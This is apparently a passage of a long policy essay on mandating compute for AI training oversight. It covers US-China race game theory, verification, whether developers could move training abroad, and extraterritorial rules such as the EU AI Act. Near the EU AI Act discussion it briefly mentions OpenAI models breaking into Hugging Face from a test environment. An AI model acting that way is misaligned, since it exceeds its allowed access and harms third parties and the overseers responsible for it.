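Amodei's mix of domestic rules and export controls reflects a third position, that costly oversight is worth imposing if foreign rivals bear similar costs. Its supporters accept that a country acting alone could lose ground, so they want to bind its rivals too, through agreement, pressure or both. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, lists regulatory arbitrage among four reasons to make AI rules international. It finds that international rules have strong benefits for model evaluations and risk management, the subjects closest to training oversight, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy.

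### Pressure or a treaty

Advocates of pressure on China want to keep it behind in AI. They argue that export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods abroad, would deny Chinese developers advanced chips, and that a longer lead would give American developers more room to work on safety. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that export controls protect their lead in compute.

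Supporters of a treaty want governments to slow AI development together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more cautious letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate change of pace. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Washington and Beijing to explore pacing in their talks.

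In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and would keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI unless Beijing accepts a mutual deal.

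### From prisoner's dilemma to assurance game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among American developers that AI development may soon need to slow down, but that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

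Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when that description fits two states racing to superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can check the formulas. The paper compares racing with a moratorium, and the same arithmetic works for an oversight mandate if one assumes, generously, that oversight removes all risk of disaster.

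Suppose the two countries are equally capable. Winning the race safely is worth 1 and losing it to a safe rival is worth 0. Without oversight, the winner's AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms both countries, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At a moderate level of technological uncertainty, a country that skips oversight while its rival keeps it raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. If a disaster would be half as bad as winning is good, the country's own payoffs are:

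| | Rival imposes oversight | Rival skips oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Country imposes oversight | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Country skips oversight | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The 0.53, for example, is 0.68 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.5). Skipping oversight yields more in both columns, so both countries skip it and get 0.35 each, when they could have had 0.50.

Now suppose that a disaster would be one and a half times as bad as winning is good:

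| | Rival imposes oversight | Rival skips oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Country imposes oversight | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Country skips oversight | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The country now does best by imposing oversight if its rival does, but it still does slightly better by skipping oversight if the rival skips it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Mutual oversight is stable once each side trusts the other, but mutual racing is also stable.

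The tables differ only in how bad the countries think a disaster would be, and the switch comes when the harm reaches 0.76 times the value of winning. A higher probability of disaster has the same effect. With the harm back at 0.5, the switch would come at a risk of about 18 per cent. Weak oversight is less useful and also hard to agree on. If oversight only halved the 15 per cent risk but slowed the countries just as much, the switch would come only if a disaster were at least about 2.25 times as bad as winning is good.

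A mutual halt needs a simpler calculation, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out:

break-even risk = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of disaster)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, a halt becomes stable only when the risk of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. If disaster is 9 times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. How much a country fears losing doesn't affect these figures, because it cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. Under an oversight mandate, both countries keep going and one still loses, so the size of the loss still matters. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the threshold falls from 0.76 to 0.23 if the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets.

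A deal requires both governments to believe in the danger. Suppose one thinks a disaster would be 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, and the other thinks it would be 0.5 times as bad. The less worried government skips oversight whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does better to skip it too. A president who calls the danger a hoax is therefore an obstacle to a deal even if Beijing is willing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the risk, but one of their examples is the Biden order that Trump has since repealed. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

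Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that hawks should already accept the second table. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. On that view, the first premise of the case against acting alone supports cooperation. This holds only for someone who expects those dangers to outweigh the advantage.

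### What a longer lead does to a deal

The same formulas show why the two camps hinder each other. Suppose export controls raise the American chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent when both countries behave alike. The United States would then gain from imposing oversight even if China did not, provided a disaster would be at least 0.27 times as bad as winning is good. If the two countries were evenly matched, that threshold would be about 2.2. This illustrates the pressure camp's argument that a country with a large enough lead can adopt safety measures without a deal.

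However, the level of harm needed for China to keep to a mutual deal rises from 0.76 to 1.81, because a country that expects to lose a fair race has more reason to gamble. Goldstein and Salib likewise say that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Anyone who supports both pressure and a treaty would need to offer to relax the pressure once China complied, which would give up some of the lead that made oversight feasible.

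### Racing to the Precipice

In those tables, countries choose only whether to impose oversight. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how much danger to accept. The race works like this:

1. Each team receives a random level of capability between zero and some maximum.
2. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
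3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets this maximum as how hard the AI is to develop compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. All the teams share the same level of enmity, which measures how much each minds another team's success. At full enmity, each team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

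With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every case in the table, although Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case where it is above zero. The zero risk for two teams at full enmity depends on the maximum capability, and would rise to 25 per cent if that maximum were 1.5.

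Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At half enmity, it would choose 0.6.

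This complicates the case for a treaty, because verifying compliance reveals some of each side's capabilities to its rivals. But the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between two firms that can react to each other. Both continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

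Only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing when it is high, while either can last at levels in between. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks ranks can build a larger lead before its rival responds. News of a rival's strength can make a one-off sprint more reckless, but prompt news that a rival has sped up supports restraint. Racing may also lead to secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, and that secrecy would make it harder to negotiate an end to the race.

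Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, and they only suggest that their results might extend to the United States and China. Washington would also dislike that, under their form of pacing, the leader eventually pauses while the follower continues until it catches up.

### Whether anyone can check

The tables show how much a country has to trust its rival in the assurance game. If a disaster would be 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, imposing oversight is the better choice once the country sees at least a 30 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If a disaster would be only as bad as winning is good, that chance has to be about 70 per cent. Governments that worry less about AI therefore need better verification before they will sign an agreement.

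According to the employees' letter, as quoted by Fortune, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Amodei proposes giving evaluators the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has started doing this, but a Chinese laboratory and its government would have to accept it too. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look to past cooperation between the two countries for lessons on what might be possible.

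An oversight duty is harder to check than a cap on compute, because an inspector who can measure how much computing a data centre does still has to find out what the computing is for.

Countries can evade a treaty with badly chosen terms even when inspectors can see everything. In a second paper, on what it calls governance misspecification, LawAI describes how the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that left its orbital path before completing a full circle, so the treaty didn't cover it. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree on better wording until 1979. A treaty that required 30 per cent more "training compute" for oversight would encourage the same kind of workaround.

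### Mandates that depend on what rivals do

A government can also make its own law depend on what its rivals do. The simplest version is a start clause, under which the 30 per cent duty begins only when China verifiably imposes a similar one. American developers would then never bear the duty alone. But the clause does nothing for safety until it takes effect, and if both countries pass one, each can wait for the other indefinitely. It also lets politicians support oversight without ever imposing it, since they can always call China's rules inadequate. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, critics of the 2025 superintelligence statement made a related complaint that it gave no details of how a moratorium would work. Its defenders replied that a public consensus encourages people to work out the details.

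A tightening clause begins with a smaller duty that applies whatever the rival does. If the duty starts at 10 per cent of the compute used for other work, a developer with 100 units keeps about 91 for that work, compared with 77 at 30 per cent. The higher rate takes effect once inspectors confirm that the rival has matched it. This gives the rival a reason to match the higher rate and lets inspectors practise on the smaller duty first.

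Under a suspension clause, the full duty applies from a fixed date, and the regulator lifts it if a rival trains a frontier model without comparable oversight. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of mutual racing later can keep firms pacing themselves now, and the clause is meant to work the same way. The clause depends on fast detection. A rival that secretly skips a 30 per cent requirement for six months does as much other work in that time as a compliant developer with the same compute would do in 7.8 months. That 1.8-month gain is a large part of a lead of three to six months.

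To stop suspensions of oversight from becoming a habit, the law could name who decides, require published evidence and end each suspension after six months unless the regulator renews it. But between equal rivals, a country that thinks a disaster would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as winning would be good is better off keeping its own oversight even when the other side cheats, so its threat to suspend that oversight is not credible. It would need a penalty that leaves its own safeguards in place, such as tighter chip controls.

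## Whether frontier developers could move abroad

Any mandate, including one that depends on what rivals do, works only on developers that the government can still reach. An American frontier developer would find it very hard to leave the United States if the government objected. It could much more easily keep its headquarters in San Francisco and train its next model in another country, which a mandate covering only training on American soil would not prevent.

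### What a rule can attach to

A frontier developer has a legal seat, staff, chips, model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and a site for each training run. These need not be in the same country. A Californian company might employ researchers in London, rent chips in Malaysia for one training run and then copy the weights to data centres on three continents. A legislature could attach a duty to any of the five:

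| Part of the developer | What a rule could cover | How a developer could avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Every model that a company based in the country trains anywhere | Move the parent company abroad |
| Staff | Work that people do inside the country | Hire or transfer researchers abroad |
| Chips | The use or export of chips that the country controls | Find chips that the country doesn't control |
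| Model weights | Sending the weights abroad | Train abroad, so that the weights never leave |
| Training site | Training runs inside the country | Rent a data centre elsewhere |

American law already uses the legal seat in this way. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying customers if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American developer can therefore put chips in Malaysia without a licence, but would probably lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters. A training mandate could use the same test and cover every run by a company with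 an American parent, wherever the chips are.

The location of a developer's staff is a weaker basis for a rule, because developers hire abroad for many reasons. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been taking record amounts of office space in London. Both companies still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Weights are the easiest part of a frontier developer to move, since they are a large computer file. A Biden administration rule put the weights of some models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The government would now have to act case by case to keep a developer's weights in the country.

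### The Redwood argument

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the fullest case that developers can't move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers a company that wants to escape American government leverage altogether. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

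The first obstacle to moving abroad is getting the chips out. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it sells nothing. A frontier developer would have almost no chance of doing this secretly, because it would have to move millions of chips out of data centres that are easy to watch, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.

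A company that left its chips behind would still need deals with foreign banks, landlords or governments. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He could use it to freeze the company's funds and stop it from transferring its model weights. Breaking either law is a crime that can lead to prison, and the banks, cloud providers and shipping firms that helped would also be liable.

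Individual employees could probably still leave with their own savings and start again abroad. Redwood thinks the company would lose its competitive position this way unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and Washington could press foreign chipmakers, which rely on American equipment and software, not to supply the new company. The company could not raise money from American investors or use any international bank that wants to do business in the United States, so even paying salaries would be hard. Without its old weights, it would have to train a new model from scratch. If it had smuggled them out, the sudden appearance of a very capable model without a large training run would look suspicious.

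Redwood compares a frontier developer's departure to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects the president, Congress and most of the public to support blocking it. It expects the same response to a move to an allied country, since the United States has pressed its allies before. For example, the United States used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

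The parts about chips and money are convincing, because they rest on powers that presidents have used many times. The political step is a forecast, but a recent episode supports it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rule-making. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone for 18 days. A government willing to do this over a disputed security flaw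 would probably do at least as much to a developer that was preparing to move abroad.

### Courts and a sympathetic president

The June order also showed on what grounds a developer might challenge restrictions on a move. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses and users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The order nevertheless applied to foreigners of every nationality. A developer moving to Britain or Canada could likewise object that the provision does not cover its destination. The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials". A company that sued over the order on 23 June argued that this exemption covers Anthropic's models, and a relocating developer could argue the same about its weights. Redwood's statement that moving a developer's intellectual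 property would be illegal is therefore too confident.

The strongest objection to the June order is that Fable's users get answers without ever receiving the model, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exported anything. This objection would be much less useful to a developer that wanted to relocate, because it would be sending the weights themselves abroad, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control. Even a developer with a good case would have to either move first and risk prosecution or wait for a judgment while its rivals trained new models. Winning the right to export its weights would still not allow it to export its chips.

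The possibility of a sympathetic president is a bigger weakness in the argument, since these laws allow a president to block a departure but don't require him to. The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports. Redwood replies that chip sales keep profits and jobs in America and that the government can stop them later, whereas a developer that has left is very hard to bring back. A president who disliked the mandate could also simply decline to enforce it, and then developers would have little reason to leave. To gain from moving abroad, they would need a president who enforced the mandate but let them escape it, followed by successors who didn't punish them for leaving.

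Unequal treatment is more likely. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute accuses the government of using export controls selectively against a firm it disfavoured. If developers need the president's permission to leave, he might grant it to those on good terms with the White House and refuse it to critics.

### Slow drift

A developer can also move its training gradually, by building or renting new data centres abroad and leaving the old ones where they are. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute, all in the United States, doubles its total every year and puts half of each year's new capacity abroad:

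| | Compute at home | Compute abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After one year | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| After two years | 250 | 150 | 38% |
| After three years | 450 | 350 | 44% |

After two years the developer has more compute abroad than it had in total at the start, although it hasn't moved any chips and its American capacity has more than doubled. It could run its next big training job entirely outside the country. The immobility of data centres is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because in a fast-growing industry the location of new ones matters more.

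Redwood expects even gradual moves abroad to provoke a backlash, and notes that a company that moved would still depend on American banks and cloud providers. These pressures could give the government some leverage over the company, but they wouldn't help a regulator whose mandate covers only training inside the United States, because a developer training abroad would be breaking no rule. The Biden administration had required companies to keep at least half their compute in the country, but that requirement is no longer in force. Redwood also found no reliable estimates of where each frontier developer's compute is, so there is no good public baseline for measuring moves abroad.

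The remedy is to attach the duty to the company as well as to the site. An American developer would then still be bound by it when training in Malaysia, and could escape only by moving its parent company, the move the government is best able to block. Inspectors would still find it harder to check a data centre in Malaysia than one in Texas, so the regulator would need the right to demand records from the parent. The government's hold would also weaken as developers moved more of their chips abroad, because a company with half its chips abroad would lose less by leaving than one with all of them at home.

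### Leaving a state

None of these barriers hinders a move from California to another state. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin needs no export licence, keeps its banks and investors, and can keep using the same data centres. Rubio-Licht (2026) observes in *The Deep View* article *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that without a federal law, regulation goes only as far as a state's border. A state can still regulate a company that leaves if its law covers models offered to its residents. A company could much more easily escape a duty that depended on having a headquarters or laboratory in California.

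California has one agreement with a developer about staying in the state. In October 2025 OpenAI was converting its business into a new kind of for-profit company and needed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to object. Bonta told Fortune that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is weaker. It commits OpenAI to keeping the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its for-profit company in the state, but subject to the directors' legal duties and the nonprofit's mission. It also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of California, which implies that a move is possible. The agreement doesn't mention where OpenAI trains its models.

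### What happened after past threats

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the best-known threat in May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he said OpenAI would try to comply but could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to. Two days later he wrote that the company was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Altman was threatening to withdraw from the EU market. OpenAI was already based in San Francisco, so this was not a threat to relocate, although people often cite it as one.

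The California case was closer to relocation. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the company's restructuring, a decision that would have put about $19 billion of funding at risk. The company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Seven weeks later it signed the agreement with Bonta. The dispute was about charity law and a large amount of funding, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an oversight duty.

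The company did not leave in either case. But a threat to leave can still succeed if it persuades legislators to soften a rule. When Altman made his remarks in 2023, he also said he had heard that the EU's draft was "going to get pulled back". Records of company moves would not show this effect. If Redwood is right that developers can't leave the United States, Congress can safely ignore such threats, while a state legislature has more reason to take them seriously.

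California may soon provide a better test. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. Two days earlier Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The largest developers had already been asking for stricter state rules. OpenAI requested a monitoring duty in August, and in October Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Companies preparing to leave would have little reason to ask for such rules, though neither company asked for anything like 30 per cent more training compute.

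### Evidence from other industries

Economists have long tested the idea that strict environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with weaker ones. Rema Hanna's 2010 paper *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* is especially relevant because it studies American multinationals. Hanna used records from 1966 to 1999 to compare firms by how heavily the Clean Air Act's amendments affected them. Regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, where the weakest rules would be expected. The firms stayed American but grew somewhat faster abroad, which looks like a gradual shift of activity abroad.

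Research on the EU's emissions trading system has found less movement. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied the emissions that 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the system, reported by region from 2007 to 2014. If the system had pushed production out of Europe, the regulated companies' emissions elsewhere should have risen relative to those of the other companies. The team found no evidence of this. But permits were cheap or free for many firms in those years, and a shift in investment like the one Chen and colleagues found can come years before production moves.

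For technology companies, the closest parallel is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. These declines are large, but they cover only the first few months, and some investors may have waited to see how regulators would apply the law. They are also weak evidence of relocation, because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company is. A start-up that moved to Boston and kept its European customers would still have had to comply.

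These studies average over hundreds or thousands of firms, but only a handful of American companies build frontier models. A regulator can watch so few companies individually, and a bank or cloud provider would notice if one tried to leave. However, the averages offer little reassurance because a single departure could remove a large part of the country's AI capability.

Knowledge is also far more mobile in AI than in cement or steel. A researcher who knows which training methods worked can take that knowledge abroad, and export licensing will not stop a citizen from changing jobs. Redwood doubts that such expertise is enough to compete with the leading American companies, and that doubt is plausible as long as chips are scarce. Heavy-handed controls could even speed up the loss of expertise. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign nationals from accessing model weights would make it very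 difficult for American developers to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Those researchers would presumably work elsewhere.

### Signs that relocation has begun

New offices and data centres abroad do not by themselves show that a mandate is driving developers out, because developers also build them to find electricity, staff and customers. Stronger evidence would be foreign training growing faster than it would have without the mandate. One test is to compare developers that the mandate covers with similar ones just below its threshold, before and after the legislature announces the mandate. If the share of training done abroad rose only among the covered developers, that would be good evidence that the mandate was moving training abroad.

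Some single events would also suggest that a developer was moving abroad. It might train its most capable model in another country after training all the earlier ones at home, or transfer ownership of its weights to a foreign affiliate. It might apply for a licence to export chips it already uses, or relocate the senior researchers who run its training. A change in the parent company's legal seat would be the clearest sign, but it would probably come last.

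Data centre contracts are likely to give the earliest warning of a move abroad, since a developer has to secure power and chips long before a large training run starts. But companies rarely publish which contracts are for training and which are for serving customers. A government could require frontier developers to report where they do each large training run. It would need to start collecting these reports before the mandate took effect to have a baseline for comparison.

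## Rules that reach foreign developers, and products withheld from the European Union

A government that can't see where a developer trains its models can still regulate which models the developer sells in the country. It could let a company offer a model there only if the company had trained it with the required oversight, wherever the training took place. Such a rule has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to companies or conduct outside the country's borders. A developer could avoid the rule only by giving up the market, not by relocating, because a model trained in a data centre in Malaysia would have to meet the same conditions as one trained in Texas.

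Whether a developer would do that depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, the 30 per cent requirement adds $300 million, and the developer expects to earn $2 billion from the model worldwide before paying for training. If the mandate covers only training inside the country, moving the training run abroad saves up to $300 million. If it covers sales, the developer saves that sum only by withdrawing, which makes financial sense if the country provides less than 15 per cent of its expected earnings, because it would then lose less than $300 million by leaving.

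American developers would be very unlikely to give up their American customers, so a United States rule on AI sales would be an effective way to regulate them. It would do less to prevent displacement, because a Chinese rival would have to comply only to sell to Americans. It could still train models without oversight for customers elsewhere, for the Chinese government and for its own research.

### What triggers the existing laws

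The main law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. Its *Article 2* covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

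The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. *Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, explains that without this rule, a European company could avoid the Act by sending data to a contractor abroad, who would run a high-risk AI system on it and return the results without the system entering the EU. The rule applies to AI systems, the finished products, but not to the models inside them.

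The EU AI Act has a larger gap for training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and another recital excludes models that a company uses only for internal work that doesn't affect outsiders. A developer that keeps its best model in its own laboratory in California therefore has no obligations under the Act for that model. If it sells the model in the EU, it has to account for how it built the model, because the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main pretraining run. But some of the dangers that training oversight is meant to reduce arise before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so from a test environment.

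California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. Neither threshold depends on where the developer trains its models. The larger developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the EU's rules for models largely leave out.

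New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. To escape the law, a developer would have to both move its laboratory out of New York and give up its customers there. A costly training mandate would likewise need to cover developers that have either a laboratory or customers in the jurisdiction.

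Under *Recital 106* of the AI Act, a developer that offers a model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. The policy has to respect opt-outs by authors and publishers who don't want their work mined for data. The stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by using lower copyright standards abroad. The law firm Freshfields concludes that a developer may have to respect these opt-outs worldwide unless it keeps the model out of the EU.

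Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. Copyright law is territorial, so copying that is legal in the United States doesn't normally become illegal because someone later sells a product in France. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the resulting clash with the recital. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital extends the copyright policy to foreign training but doesn't mention the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data. Recitals also only help courts interpret a law, so a legislature that wanted a training mandate to cover foreign data centres would do better to put that in the binding text.

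Companies may find other ways around a sales rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision". For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the legal definition. An AI developer could similarly try to distance its models from the EU market. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the Act could raise the development costs of affected projects by up to 17 per cent, which would give companies a reason to avoid it. But they found little documented avoidance of the Act so far, so most of their examples come from other industries.

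### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, even though the EU requires this only for products sold in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that title, she sets out five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, targets of regulation that can't move away, and products that are costly to make in separate versions for each market.

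The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so it meets the condition on market size for most products. Britain probably doesn't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that it lacks "the EU's market-shaping power". For a training mandate, though, population matters less than the share of a developer's earnings that comes from the market. A British mandate at the cost assumed above would probably lead developers to withdraw, and an EU mandate might too if most of their income came from America and Asia.

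Regulatory capacity means having both the expertise to check compliance and the power to punish. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, twice what it would save by skipping the oversight in the example above. The fine alone would therefore deter a developer that expected at least an even chance of getting caught. Those odds would be hard for a regulator in Brussels to achieve, because it would have to check the records of a training run that ended months earlier on another continent.

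The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, but it doesn't require developers to devote any set amount of compute to oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems.

Bradford's condition about targets is the reason to regulate sales to customers rather than data centres. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas data centres are capital, which can move to a country with weaker rules.

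The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, may fail even though nobody wants to train a frontier model twice, because a developer could pretrain a model once and post-train it twice. Suppose pretraining takes 80 units of compute, ordinary post-training takes 20 and the required oversight takes 30. One compliant model for the whole world would need 130 units. A second version without the oversight, for sale elsewhere, would reuse the pretraining and need another 20, for a total of 150.

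The second version costs little to make, but it saves no money, because the developer has already paid for the oversight to sell in the regulated market. It would make sense only if customers elsewhere preferred it, perhaps because the overseen model was slower or refused more requests. DeepMind's debate training made its model better at maths, so customers might well prefer the overseen model. On these figures, a developer that serves the regulated market has good reason to sell the overseen model everywhere.

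A one-month review before release is much easier to confine to one market. The developer can launch in the United States on schedule and release later in Europe, or not at all. Non-divisibility explains why a company that sells in a strict market might use a single version worldwide, but it doesn't give the company a reason to sell there.

### Open-weight models from abroad

A sales rule works best when the developer wants revenue from the customers it covers, but the developer of an open-weight model may not be selling anything. Under the AI Act, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and the exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those that pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that uploads a frontier model is therefore legally required to carry out the same evaluations and adopt the same safeguards as OpenAI. If that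 company has no staff, property or paying customers in Europe, the Commission has no sales to block and will struggle to collect a fine.

It could instead act against companies within its reach, such as the repository, cloud providers and businesses that build the model into their products. This would keep a banned model out of most banks and hospitals, which have lawyers and fear fines. It would do little to stop individuals or small firms from using copies they had already downloaded, since nobody can recall the file.

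The developer can also rule out European use in its licence. According to the digital marketing news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines hold the original developer responsible for the model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If a European business builds a model into a product despite such an exclusion, that business takes on the developer's duties.

This shift of responsibility is manageable for some duties, since a business can test a model it didn't build and add filters to it. But it can't supervise a training run that has already finished. For that business, a training mandate would amount to a ban on the model unless the regulator accepted supervised retraining as a substitute. Nobody has shown that retraining at the end gives the same assurance as oversight throughout. A ban would also be costly for customers, because many businesses on OpenRouter already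 use cheap Chinese models.

### Apple's withheld features

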